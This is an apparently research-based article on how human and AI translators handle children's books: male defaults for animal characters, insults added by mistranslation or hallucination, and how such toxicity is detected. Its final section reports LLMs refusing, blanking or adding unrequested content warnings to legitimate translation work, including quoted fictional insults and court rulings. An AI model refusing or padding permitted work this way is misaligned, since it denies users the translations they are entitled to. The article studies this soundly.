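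Sometimes a translator has to add a pronoun because the target language uses more pronouns than the source. In a Swedish book by Sofia Chanfreau, a grizzly bear sits in a bathtub with "the fur" full of shampoo. Dutch normally needs a possessive there, so the translator wrote "zijn" ("his") fur. The translator also restructured the sentence and added a "hij" ("he") that the grammar did not require.

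Wijers and Mihlic also report patterns by species. Dogs and dragons usually became male, as did trolls and monsters, especially threatening ones. Cats were almost always female unless they were naughty, pets or main characters. The pattern for cats is tentative because only 11 of the 167 characters in the three sets became female, and one Hungarian kitten became "he" in English.

Translators seldom explain how they choose an animal's sex, but Anthea Bell, who translated German children's books into English, did. *The neuter in language and neutrality in literature* (Pieciul-Karmińska, 2019) summarises how she chose for a mouse, a dog, a cat and a toad. She made dominant animals male and subordinate ones female. A translator who follows that rule can produce a fair number of female animals and still put the males in charge, and counting pronouns would not reveal the pattern.

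### How much is grammar, and how much is chance

As with human characters, a masculine pronoun is weak evidence of bias when the noun requires one. All the unnamed characters in the German translations took the gender of their nouns, so the 69% partly reflects which German nouns are masculine. In the Dutch set, 64 of the 79 choices followed ordinary grammatical patterns and 15 did not, so at least 42 of the 57 masculine characters followed those patterns.

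Dutch convention allows "hij" for any noun of common gender, the class that combines the old masculine and feminine. Wijers and Mihlic doubt that readers take this "hij", or French and German masculines, as neutral. They also stress that translators could have kept "het" for neuter nouns such as "paard" (horse) and "monster". Both points are sound, but they mean that the Dutch figures mostly measure a convention of the language rather than the preferences of the translators of the 24 books.

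The English figures are the best evidence of preference, since English grammar permits "it", "he" or "she" for any animal. But they cover only 56 characters, and those were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true masculine share could lie anywhere from about 39% to 65%. Three translators, one of them with a co-translator on one book, produced 12 of the 18 English translations, and a translator who likes "he" will use it for a whole cast. Illustrations may also have guided some choices, which a search of the text would not show.

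None of this plausibly explains why 29 characters became male and only one became female. The study is evidence that human translators into English strongly favor the masculine by default, but it does not establish a precise rate.

### What LLMs write about a bear

For LLMs, the closest evidence comes from story writing, not translation. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), the University of Washington study mentioned earlier, gave six models the opening of an English story in which a bear says "I must go to the river". The models had to continue from the bear's arrival in up to three sentences. The researchers also swapped the bear for six other animals and the river for a farm, a kitchen or a store. They requested 50 stories for each combination of animal and place at each of two or three temperatures per model, 23,800 in all.

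Software then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. The researchers checked it against 200 stories they had labelled by hand, and it was 95% accurate overall. But about a fifth of the stories it labelled feminine were not, so the feminine share in the results may be slightly too high.

The comparison with people comes from an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, conducted for *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an article in the online data journalism magazine The Pudding. In that survey, 1,327 people each completed almost the same sentence about one of the seven animals, and the sentence always included the river.

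| Who completed the story | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| All six models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| All six, river stories only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
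| People, river stories only | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

The models differ far more in how often they write "he" than in how often they write "she". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the animal male in nearly two-thirds of its stories, compared with 40% for the company's older GPT-4o, so newer models are not necessarily more balanced. Companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

A character's gender depended more on the type of animal than on the model's temperature, which made little difference across the settings tested, from 0.5 to 1.25. Dogs were male in 67% of the stories and bears in 62%, while birds were gender-neutral in 96%. Of 3,400 bears, eight were female. About half of all the female characters were cats.

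Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. That figure compares the models' stories from all four settings with a survey of people that used only the river. In the river stories alone, people wrote female characters about five times as often as the models did, and they also wrote more male ones. The human stories had three male animals for every female, and the models' stories had eleven. The survey respondents were readers of The Pudding who answered through social media or email, and more of them were women than men, so they do not represent the public.

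Some of the male bias was probably already in the training text. The Pudding examined about 300 popular picture books in English and found twice as many male animals as female ones. Older prize-winning books were more uneven. Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011) reports that between 1938 and 2000, only one winner of the Caldecott Medal, an American picture-book prize, had a central female animal character but no central male one.

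Picture books can't explain all the neutral stories, though. Only 2% of the animals in The Pudding's books were called "it", while the models used neutral pronouns in 38% of their stories and no pronoun in another 19%. Walsh suspects that the models were trained to avoid gender, which may explain some of the difference. The shortness of the task must also explain some of it, since people avoided "he" and "she" in almost half of their stories too. "He" is much easier to avoid in three sentences about an unnamed bear than in thirty pages about a bear with a name.

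### Is AI worse than human translators?

Human translators into English made 52% of the unmarked characters male and 2% female in one study, while LLMs made 41% male and 2% female in the other. The studies differ in almost every other way too, so the lower male share for LLMs doesn't show that they are less biased than human translators.

The translators worked on whole books, with named heroes, trolls and dragons. The LLMs wrote up to three sentences about an unnamed bear or bird, the kind of character most likely to remain "it" in either study. A model translating from Hungarian also has to decide how to translate each "őt", which can mean "him" or "her", whereas a model writing freely can avoid pronouns. The LLMs' habit of avoiding gender might carry over into translation, or it might disappear as soon as the character has a name.

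A matched comparison would use several human and several AI translations of each book. Native speakers would read the originals and list the characters whose sex is unclear from both the text and the pictures. People who didn't know which translations were AI would then record the sex of every listed character in each translation. The AI translations would have to include repeated runs at ordinary settings, both with the whole book at once and page by page.

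Comparing several human translations of each book matters because translators make different choices. They also differ when translating from English. In *Charlotte's Web*, E. B. White uses "he" or "she" for most animals and neuter pronouns for others. *Chinese Translations of Third-Person Pronouns for Talking and Non-talking Animals* compares eight Chinese versions of the novel, four of which largely keep this pattern. A researcher who used only one version to represent human translation would have gotten a result that depended on the version chosen.

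The comparison would also need many more characters. With 56 on each side, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages. Detecting a 10-point difference would take around 380 on each side. That number would be somewhat lower if both sides translate the same characters, but higher if characters in the same book tend to share a pronoun.

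Researchers could then isolate the causes with short test scenarios like those Zahraei and Emami wrote about people. They could write a Finnish sentence about a bear, add a name, a line of dialogue or a coat, one at a time, and see when the pronoun in the English translation changes from "it" to "he".

Such a test also has to define what counts as unbiased. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), which studied sentences about jobs, argues for using more than one reference point. For animals, the choice of reference point could change whether a translation counts as biased. A translation with two male animals for every female one would match English picture books and improve greatly on the human translations in the Hungarian study, but it would still add a male majority that was not in the source text.

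### Should an unmarked animal stay "it"?

Finkley and colleagues argue that calling animals "it" can make the bias worse. If a model avoids gender in most stories and writes "he" in nearly all the rest, a child who reads many of them meets many neutral and male animals but almost no females. In the stories where the models did choose a sex, 95% of the animals were male. The researchers call this erasure, and they would rather have developers spread the sexes more evenly than train models to avoid them. Lead author Imani Finkley told the University of Washington that the models' neutrality removed "all non-masculine identities", since the models used "they" for a single character only twice.

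The river stories support part of this argument. Compared with people, the models wrote about a fifth fewer male animals but about four-fifths fewer female ones, so the additional neutral characters mostly replaced females. But the differences between models count against the argument. OLMo was the most neutral and had the second-highest share of females. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and its additional gendered characters were nearly all male, so reducing neutrality would not by itself restore the female animals.

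Even when a text uses "it" for an animal, readers may picture a male and say "he" when reading aloud. Walsh, in *Animal characters*, cites a 1987 study in which mothers reading picture books aloud made animals of unstated sex male 95% of the time.

In translation, the author has already decided the character's gender, and sometimes that decision is the point of the story. Paul Maar's German books feature a creature called das Sams, a neuter noun. When asked whether it is a boy or a girl, it answers that it is a Sams. The Polish translator gave it a masculine name, Sobek, although Pieciul-Karmińska points out that a neuter one, Sobotko, would have worked. Balancing the number of male and female characters makes sense for new stories, but making the Sams female would have been no better than making it male, because the original supports neither.

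The case for "it" is weaker when the source language has no gendered pronouns. Hungarian "ő" normally refers to a person, or to an animal treated as one. Translating it as "him" gives Bubble a sex, while "it" makes the character sound less like someone's friend. Wijers and Mihlic even argue that characters who stay "it" are denied full personhood. Vinczeová (2024), in *Translating genderless characters in the confinements of grammatical gender in children's literature*, cautions that the neuter can also sound dehumanising or mocking in Slovak. The Slovak translation used an old-fashioned plural of respect for a god who is both male and female, to avoid choosing one sex.

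"They" has drawbacks as well. In *It/He/They/She*, a philosophical article about real animals, Fischer and Spiehler (2023) argue that "it" presents an animal as a thing, "he" and "she" reinforce the belief that sex explains what someone is like, and "they" makes it harder to see the animal as an individual. The article doesn't recommend one pronoun over the others.

For an octopus that appears on one page, "it" is accurate and loses little. For a named hero, the most faithful English translation often repeats the name or rebuilds the sentence to avoid a pronoun, as in "Dolly helped Bubble up the slide and was waiting at the bottom." This takes effort, and when Bell translated a German story about a magical child whose sex is deliberately a mystery, the publisher wanted the text quickly. In Bell and Orgel's *Conversation*, Bell regrets not having had time to avoid the pronoun altogether.

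## Insults and sexual words that the original does not contain

A machine translation can add an insult or a sexual word to a sentence that had neither. In most of the tests below, this happened in fewer than 1% of sentences, so it is much rarer than a changed gender, though easier to notice.

Most of the measurements use sentences that researchers built from templates, and many were made on systems older than today's LLMs. They are more useful for understanding how added toxicity arises and which kinds of sentence are prone to it than for predicting how often it will appear in a particular book.

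### How an insult gets into a harmless sentence

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each way a translation can add insults or sexual words, mistranslation and hallucination. Both come from No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a translation-only system that Meta built for about 200 languages.

NLLB translated "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into Catalan as "Hola, sóc un nen malparit". It mistranslated "gangly" as "malparit", which means "bastard" or something stronger. "Gangly" is an uncommon word, so NLLB's training data probably contained few examples of how to translate it.

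"I love being chubby" became "J'adore être une grosse chatte" in French. "Grosse" (fat or big) is a blunt translation of "chubby", but "chatte" is a hallucination that matches nothing in the English. It is the everyday word for a female cat and also a vulgar word for the female genitals. French often puts a noun after "une grosse", so the system may have continued the French phrase with little influence from the English.

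A hallucination can also replace a whole sentence. In an example from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced the system, a Quechua sentence about treating symptoms came out in English as "It's a pain in the ass."

Some toxic hallucinations probably come straight from the training data. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested M2M, an older family of translation-only systems, and found toxic words in more than one in eight of its hallucinations in Tamil. Different models produced the same toxic text for several unrelated English sentences. The researchers searched the web text behind the training data and found translations that exactly matched the toxic hallucinations. A small model trained to imitate the largest one also reproduced some of its toxic hallucinations.

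LLMs hallucinate differently from conventional translation models. When Guerreiro's team introduced small errors, such as misspellings, into English sentences in March 2023, ChatGPT sometimes answered in the wrong language, wrote too much or declined to translate. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers ran the request again. LLMs can also surround a good translation with unrequested text, though neither problem necessarily involves insults. *TransClean* (2026) is a benchmark for separating the translation from the added text.

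*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) measured how often ALMA-7B-R, an LLM tuned for translation, hallucinated when translating about half a million sentences of English news. The rate ranged from 0.01% into German to 0.46% into Chinese. Quotation marks and phrases in capitals could raise the risk considerably. Children's books often use both, for dialogue and for shouted words such as "STOP!" However, the study didn't count toxic words, and most hallucinations in a storybook would presumably be nonsense rather than abuse.

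### Telling the two routes apart

The ALTI+ method divides the credit for each new token among the tokens of the source text and of the translation so far. The source contribution is the source text's total share.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "gangly" gets 30% of the credit for "malparit", the other English words get 15%, and the Catalan written so far gets 55%. The source contribution is the English words' total share, 45%. If the English words get 25% of the credit for "chatte", the system based that word mostly on the French it had already written. Costa-jussà's team treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination. In the published examples, the source contribution was highest for a correct translation, lower for the Catalan mistranslation and lowest for the French hallucination.

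Average source contribution barely differs between toxic and harmless words. Among translations of descriptive words like "gangly", it was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for harmless ones. About 46% of the toxic words were above the 40% threshold, which suggests that mistranslation causes much of the toxicity. The other 54% were below it, but so were 45% of the harmless words. Those harmless words can't all be hallucinations, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular word was hallucinated.

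The researchers got a somewhat stronger signal by also checking whether a translation was stable. They put the same description into the same sentence with 30 different nouns, as in "gangly child" and "gangly uncle", and looked at how many different translations it received. Their measure was Gini impurity:

**Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)**

Each p is the share of the sentences that used a particular translation. The score is 0 if all 30 sentences used the same translation and about 0.97 if each used a different one. A score above 0.9 requires at least 11 different translations of one description.

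Toxicity appeared in 0.60% of translations with a source contribution below 40% and an impurity above 0.9, twice the usual rate of 0.30%. These translations made up 11% of the total but only 22% of the toxic ones, so using these thresholds to detect toxicity would miss more than three-quarters of toxic translations. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest using them to explain added toxicity, not to detect it.

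A parent or publisher cannot measure source contribution in ChatGPT. ALTI+ needs access to a model's internal calculations, so Guerreiro and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the part of their study that used it. With a commercial LLM, an outsider has to judge how an insult got into the translation by checking whether anything in the source text could have produced it.

### Which sentences attracted insults in 2022

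The Catalan and French examples come from a test in which the researchers had NLLB translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages, then searched the translations for words on toxicity lists. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a dataset that combines templates such as "I am a [description] [person]" with nearly 600 descriptions. None of the English sentences contained a word on the English list, so any match in a translation was potential added toxicity.

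The share of toxic translations ranged from 0% to 5%, depending on the language. The upper limit partly reflects the researchers' decision to exclude languages with rates above 5%, whose word lists they considered faulty. The rate was below 1% in 151 of the 164 languages, and the average was 0.36%. These are historical figures for one translation-only system, but the test still provides the most detailed account of which words lead to toxic translations.

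NLLB added toxicity most often when translating sentences with nonsense words, in 3.0% of translations. The rate was 1.5% for descriptions of sexual orientation, 0.7% for gender and sex, and 0.4% for ability. The dataset has only eight nonsense words, including "blicket", "coodle" and "tulver", which come from a 1991 experiment on how young children learn new words. A children's book about an invented creature called a blicket would therefore contain the kind of sentence in which NLLB most often added toxicity.

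NLLB's translations of "doff", one of the eight, were toxic unusually often. The researchers point out that the word resembles "dof", South African slang for "stupid". A smaller version of NLLB didn't have the problem. The larger model may have been better at guessing the meaning of misspelled slang, which helps with translating text messages but can cause errors with made-up words.

Barrault and colleagues found something similar for speech translation, but this only partly confirms the result, because they also worked at Meta and used the same kind of template. The category also has so few words that one or two, like "doff", can raise its average. Someone reviewing a translated book can reasonably check invented words first, but can't assume that 3% of the sentences containing them will have an insult.

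The eight nouns with the highest rates of toxic translations were "parent", "grandparent", "father", "dad", "grandfather", "grandpa", "grandmother" and "grandma". Grandparents are common in picture books, but the toxic word was usually not the translation of the noun. In 76% of the toxic translations it corresponded to the description, in 17% to another word in the template, and in only 7% to the noun. A sentence about a chubby grandma was more likely to produce a toxic translation than one about a chubby neighbour, but the toxic word usually corresponded to "chubby". The researchers don't explain why, and the pattern was weaker in the smaller model.

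Templates that expressed love or hate also produced more toxicity than neutral ones, and those with "I hate" and "are the worst" were among the most toxic. Characters in children's books often talk like this, but the result may not apply to them, because a template about hating a whole group of people is much harsher than "I hate peas".

The same word could be translated safely in one sentence and toxically in another. "Queer" appeared in roughly 780 different English sentences, and 374 of their Kinyarwanda translations, 218 of the French and 24 of the Catalan contained a toxic mistranslation of it. An author may use the word in its older sense of "strange", and testing its translation in one sentence wouldn't show that it is safe in the rest of the book.

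### How often newer systems were flagged in 2026

The most recent large measurement is in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, March 2026), which compares two new Meta systems with the older NLLB and with Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose LLM from Google. It measures toxicity with a classifier instead of a word list. The classifier, OmniTOX, estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic.

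The classifier first produces a raw score, the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds: ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Some languages score higher than others even when the text is harmless. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each language's average score for a set of non-toxic sentences. Added toxicity is then the difference between the translation and the source text:

**added toxicity = (target score − average for target language) − (source score − average for source language)**

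They flagged a translation only if it met two conditions:

1. Its added toxicity was above a threshold, which they set separately for each pair of languages where they could. They chose the threshold to be wrong about 5% of the time.
2. The classifier gave the translation more than a 20% probability of being toxic.

In the following example, with invented numbers, one source sentence has two possible translations and the threshold is 1.0.

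| | Source text | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of toxicity | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Raw score | −4.6 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Average for the language | −4.6 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Added toxicity | – | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Flagged? | – | No | Yes |

Translation A is above the threshold, but its 5% probability is too low to meet the second condition. Without that condition, small changes between two harmless sentences would cause many flags.

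The researchers applied this to translations between English and other languages, with 207 languages in the dataset:

| System | Type | Flagged, into English | Flagged, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-3B | Translation-only | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | Translation-only | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | LLM adapted for translation | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma-3-27B | General-purpose LLM | 0.25% | 0.06% |

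All the rates are below 1.5%, and the researchers conclude that none of the systems added a meaningful amount of toxicity. Gemma did better than the older NLLB when translating into English and about equally well when translating out of it. The classifier flagged more translations into English than out of it for every system, but this may be because it recognises insults more readily in English, which made up the largest share of its training data, about 21%.

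These figures are reassuring for plain sentences, but the test was unlikely to find added toxicity. It used BOUQuET, a collection of sentences that professionals wrote to be non-toxic, and Alastruey and colleagues caution that it may be poor at triggering added toxicity.

They also used BOUQuET to calculate the average score for each language, to set the thresholds and to report the rates. A threshold usually fits the sentences used to set it better than it fits new ones. If the translations under test scored like those used to set the thresholds, about 5% would meet the first condition by design, and the second condition would account for most of the drop to the published rates. A folk tale with wolves and beheadings might have more sentences that pass 20%, and the flagging rate could change even if the translation were perfect.

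An average over 207 languages can also hide a high rate in one of them. If each language had the same number of sentences, an average of 0.06% could in principle mean that one language had a rate above 12% and the others had a rate of zero. The researchers didn't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which families are more likely to use.

### What a small rate means for a whole book

A rate per sentence sounds smaller than the corresponding risk for a book. If each sentence has a probability p of a flag, and the sentences are independent, then:

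**chance of at least one flag in n sentences = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If Gemma translates a 300-sentence children's book into English, its rate of 0.25% gives a chance of about 53% that at least one sentence is flagged (1 − 0.9975³⁰⁰). For a book translated out of English, its rate of 0.06% gives a chance of about 16%. The average number of flags per book is 0.75 into English and 0.18 out of English. The older NLLB's rate of 1.10% into English gives a 96% chance of at least one flag.

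Many sentences in a picture book repeat, so they aren't independent. If 60 of the 300 sentences are the same refrain, always translated the same way, the book has only 241 different sentences. The chance of at least one flag, at Gemma's flag rate for translations into English, then falls from 53% to 45%. The average number of flags stays at 0.75, because a flagged refrain would count 60 times.

A flag is a classifier's guess, and when real insults are very rare, wrong guesses can easily outnumber them, so none of this means that half of all translated books contain an added insult. The human checks in the 2022 study show how much wrong guesses matter. Native speakers checked every sentence that the word lists had flagged in eight languages, first for the HolisticBias sentences and then for FLORES-200, a standard set of more formal sentences.

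| Target language | HolisticBias: flagged | HolisticBias: confirmed | FLORES-200: flagged | FLORES-200: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 23 | 4 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 9 | 0 |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0 | 0 |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

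With the same translation system and lists, 94% of the flags were correct in sentences about people's bodies, identities and disabilities, but only 5 of 37 were correct in ordinary sentences. OmniTOX works differently, so its share of false alarms may differ, but Alastruey's team published no human check of its flags. The 53% is therefore the chance that at least one sentence will be flagged for someone to check, under test conditions that no real book matches.

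### A test with harder sentences

Alastruey's team suggests improving on BOUQuET by using sentences that are more likely to trigger toxicity, and cites Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, extended the HolisticBias approach to about six million sentences in English and seven other languages: French, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese. Tan's team used part of the collection to test NLLB.

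The rule for counting added toxicity was fairly strict. With a word list, a machine translation counted only if it contained more listed words than both the source text and a human translation. With the MuTox classifier, the machine translation had to score at least 0.9 and the human translation below 0.5. Comparing against a human translation helps exclude cases where the natural word in the target language is on the list.

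The highest levels of added toxicity that the researchers found were 1.7% by the word list and 2.3% by the classifier. Descriptions of disability caused the most added toxicity in translations from English, and descriptions of body type caused the most in translations into English. Children's authors often introduce a character by body type, such as a tubby bear or a lanky uncle, so the result for translations into English is more relevant to picture books.

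Comparing the 2.3% with Gemma's 0.25% doesn't show how harder sentences would affect an LLM, because the system, the detector and the counting rule were all different. Testing this directly would require running current LLMs on the harder sentences, ideally with some invented words and talking animals added, and having native speakers check the flags.

### When a donkey sets off the detector

The simplest way to detect toxic words is with a word list. A list is quick to use and easy to inspect, and the lists for NLLB cover 200 languages. The classifier Detoxify covers seven, according to *ReSeTOX* (2023). But checking for listed words doesn't reveal which meaning of a word the author intended.

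False matches are a particular problem in animal stories. *No Language Left Behind* explains that people often disguise insults by using the names of animals or parts of the body, so many toxic words also have ordinary meanings. Searching only for whole words avoids matching "ass" in "bass" or "assistant", but it would still flag "The ass carried the miller's sacks."

| Word | Meaning in a children's story | Other meaning |
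|---|---|---|
| "ass" (English) | A donkey | The buttocks, or a fool |
| "tits" (English) | Small garden birds | Breasts |
| "prick" (English) | What a spindle does to a princess's finger | A penis, or an unpleasant man |
| "chatte" (French) | A female cat | The female genitals |
| "asina" (Italian) | A female donkey | A stupid woman |
| "cagna" (Italian) | A female dog | A strong insult for a woman |
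| "uilskuiken" (Dutch) | An owl chick | A nitwit |

Even "une grosse chatte", the vulgar hallucination in the "chubby" example, is a normal way to describe a big female cat, and would be a correct translation in a picture book about one.

The Italian words come from *PejorativITy* (2024), a study of 24 words, including "mucca" (cow), that have an ordinary meaning but are also used as insults for women. An Italian translation of a farmyard story could set off several false alarms just by keeping its animals female. An editor could avoid the vulgar meaning of "cagna" (female dog) by changing it to the masculine "cane", but the word would no longer show that the dog is female.

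Lists also affect what a model learns. The training data for *Fietje* (2024), a small Dutch LLM, excluded every document that contained a word on a Dutch block list. The list included "cock" and "uilskuiken", and the developer acknowledges that some entries have inoffensive meanings. This would have excluded a Dutch page that quoted an English fable about a cock and a fox. A filter like this may remove old-fashioned animal stories more often than other harmless text.

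Which words count as insulting or sexual depends on who made the list. *HALTT* (2026), a project that tracks hateful words over time, uses sources that range from 233 to 8,228 entries. The project also gives an LLM all the definitions of a word and asks whether it has both an offensive and a harmless meaning. This identifies the ambiguous entries, but someone still has to read the sentence to know which meaning applies.

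Most of the NLLB lists began as translations from American English, so they may lack local insults with no English equivalent. They may also include words that nobody finds rude, added by translators who felt obliged to translate every entry. Costa-jussà's team had to drop 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, because their software couldn't reliably split text in those languages into words.

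A list of toxic words misses any insult made only of innocent words, such as "You have the brains of a turnip." The published rates of missed toxicity don't include such cases. In the 2022 study, checkers looked at up to 300 unflagged translations per language and found missed words in no more than 2.9%, but they were told to count only other forms of words already on the list. Added insults in children's books may often be mild. A translation that calls a chubby bear "fat" would bother many parents, but a list that focuses on profanity, pornography and hate speech may not include that word.

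Classifiers can in principle use the whole sentence, so they should recognise more often when a word refers to a donkey. Their accuracy varies widely between languages. Given one toxic and one harmless sentence chosen at random, OmniTOX scores the toxic one higher about 86% of the time on average, but only 66% of the time in the weakest of the 30 languages tested. Guessing would give 50%. The developers had no test data for the more than 1,500 other languages it covers. They also warn that it scores each sentence alone and may miss an insult that depends on an earlier sentence.

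Using an LLM as the detector doesn't fully solve this. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that LLMs can recognise toxicity without special training, but that their scores can be poorly calibrated and can conflict with local norms. Translating the text into English for an English classifier also introduces errors, because the translation may add or hide insults.

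A detector for added toxicity also has to recognise toxicity in two languages. Suppose a wolf in a Turkish tale calls a goose stupid, and the English translation keeps the insult. If the detector recognises "stupid" but not its Turkish equivalent, it will wrongly flag the insult as added. If it recognises only the Turkish word, it will count the source as already toxic and can miss a much nastier word in the English. Both mistakes are most likely in stories with rude characters, which are missing from the non-toxic sentences in BOUQuET.

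## Offensive passages in the original, made harsher, softened or refused

Children's books contain plenty of deliberately nasty language. Bullies taunt their classmates, stepmothers sneer, and older books use words for ethnic groups that few authors would choose today. A translator has to judge how strong such words should be in the new language. An AI system may make them too harsh or too mild, leave them out, or refuse to translate them.

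In an invented French school story, a boy shouts "Dégage, gros tas !" at a classmate who wants to join a football game. "Dégage" is a rude way of telling someone to go away, and "gros tas", literally "big heap", is an insult for a fat person. The English version could turn out in five ways:

| Outcome | What the English reader gets |
|---|---|
| Equal strength | "Get lost, fatso!" |
| Harsher | "Piss off, you fat pig!" |
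| Softened | "Off you go, big guy!" |
| Dropped | No taunt, and the game simply continues |
| Refused | A message that the system can't translate insults, or a blank |

A parent who knows no French would notice only the refusal.

### Why one taunt can turn out five ways

To match the strength of "gros tas", a model has to capture how rude the phrase sounds to French speakers as well as what it means. Models learn how rude words are from the situations in which people use them in the training text, so a model is more likely to pick a word that is too strong or too weak when it translates into a language with little training text.

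Literal translation can make a passage harsher. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) tested LLMs on social media posts, including a football fan's tweet that used a swear word to warn people not to mess with America. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, first produced "Störe Amerika nicht" ("Don't disturb America"), which is much too mild. When the researchers instructed it to keep profanity, it translated the swear word literally, and the German seemed to be about having sex with America. The human translator had used an ordinary German idiom for picking a fight.

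Softening often comes from safety training, in which developers make insulting output less likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that without this training a model would give "fatso" a probability of 50%, "fat pig" 20% and "big guy" 30%. If the training cuts the probability of each insult to a fifth of its original value, "fatso" falls to 10% and "fat pig" to 4%. After rescaling to a total of 100%, "fatso" has 23%, "fat pig" 9% and "big guy" 68%. The mildest wording is now the most likely, although the user asked only for a translation.

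A model that has learned to avoid insults may soften or refuse them even when a fictional bully is speaking, because a quoted insult and a real one consist of the same words. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) reports that nine LLMs often refused to rewrite hate speech in a milder form. They refused more often when the text was more toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Since the task was to remove the abuse, the quoted text probably triggered the refusals, rather than the purpose of the request.

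OpenAI's rules would allow a model to translate the French taunt. According to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules let a model transform sensitive material that the user supplies, except for sexual content involving minors. A refusal would therefore be a failure of training rather than the intended policy.

Separate filtering software can also block a passage before or after the model processes it. Microsoft's published severity scale for one such filter rates some slurs quoted in research papers, dictionaries or media as "low" instead of "safe". The developer's settings then determine whether a "low" passage gets through.

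The same model can soften an insult in one attempt and drop it in another. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase an English sentence that began with "Hey" and a homophobic slur. The model replaced the slur with "individual" in two of the three paraphrases and dropped it in the third, which began "Hey there".

### When an ordinary word becomes offensive

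Old books raise a further problem because a word can become more or less offensive after the author writes it. In Astrid Lindgren's *Pippi Longstocking* (1945), Pippi boasts that her father is a "negerkung", a king of Black people. "Neger" was a common Swedish word at the time and is offensive now. The 1950 American translation made him a "cannibal king", which avoids the ethnic term but turns his subjects into cannibals. In 2015 the Swedish publisher replaced "negerkung" with "söderhavskung" ("South Sea king").

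A translation of equal strength could therefore use a word as unremarkable as "neger" was to Swedish children in 1945, or one as offensive as it is to Swedish readers today. An LLM's training text contains much recent writing, in which the word appears largely as a slur or in arguments about slurs. The model might use an English slur and make the line harsher than it was for Lindgren's first readers, soften it to "king", or refuse to translate it. If a user pastes in a single page, the model may not have the book's title or date.

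No published test seems to have measured which of these outcomes is most common for dated words in children's classics. Im and colleagues' finding about nationality suggests that ethnic terms may trigger more refusals than a taunt about someone's weight, but they tested hate speech, not old stories.

### How often models refuse to translate

Refusals are easier to count than changes of tone. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) tested two LLMs in March 2024 on 997 general sentences, translating between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene in all 20 directions. Each model was given 19,940 translations to do. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of them, and Google's PaLM-2 returned nothing for 23. The researchers checked all of these cases by hand and found that the source sentences involved subjects such as racial stereotyping, sexual content, killing, drugs or explosives.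 Google Translate didn't skip such sentences.

Whether a sentence was blocked also depended on the target language. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish, but a content filter blocked its translation into Czech. Each sentence appeared in all 20 translation directions, so GPT-3.5's 109 blank translations could have come from as few as six sentences.

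Nishimwe and colleagues found higher refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on social media posts. It refused 3% of the requests in one French-to-English collection. It refused up to 8% when the instructions included keeping profanity. It also failed to translate some texts that were very short or seemed incomplete, which could be a problem for picture books with only two or three words on a page.

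The newest test covers more recent models but much more disturbing text. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used passages from rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, most of them about sexual offences. Each of five models produced 7,200 translations between English, French, German and Italian. The researchers also counted translations to which the model had added a content warning.

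| Text | Model | Refused | Added a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentences | PaLM-2 | 0.12% | Not measured |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.55% | Not measured |
| French social media posts | Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | Not measured |
| French posts, with instructions to keep profanity | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 8% | Not measured |
| Severe court passages | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0% |
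| | Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| | Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% |

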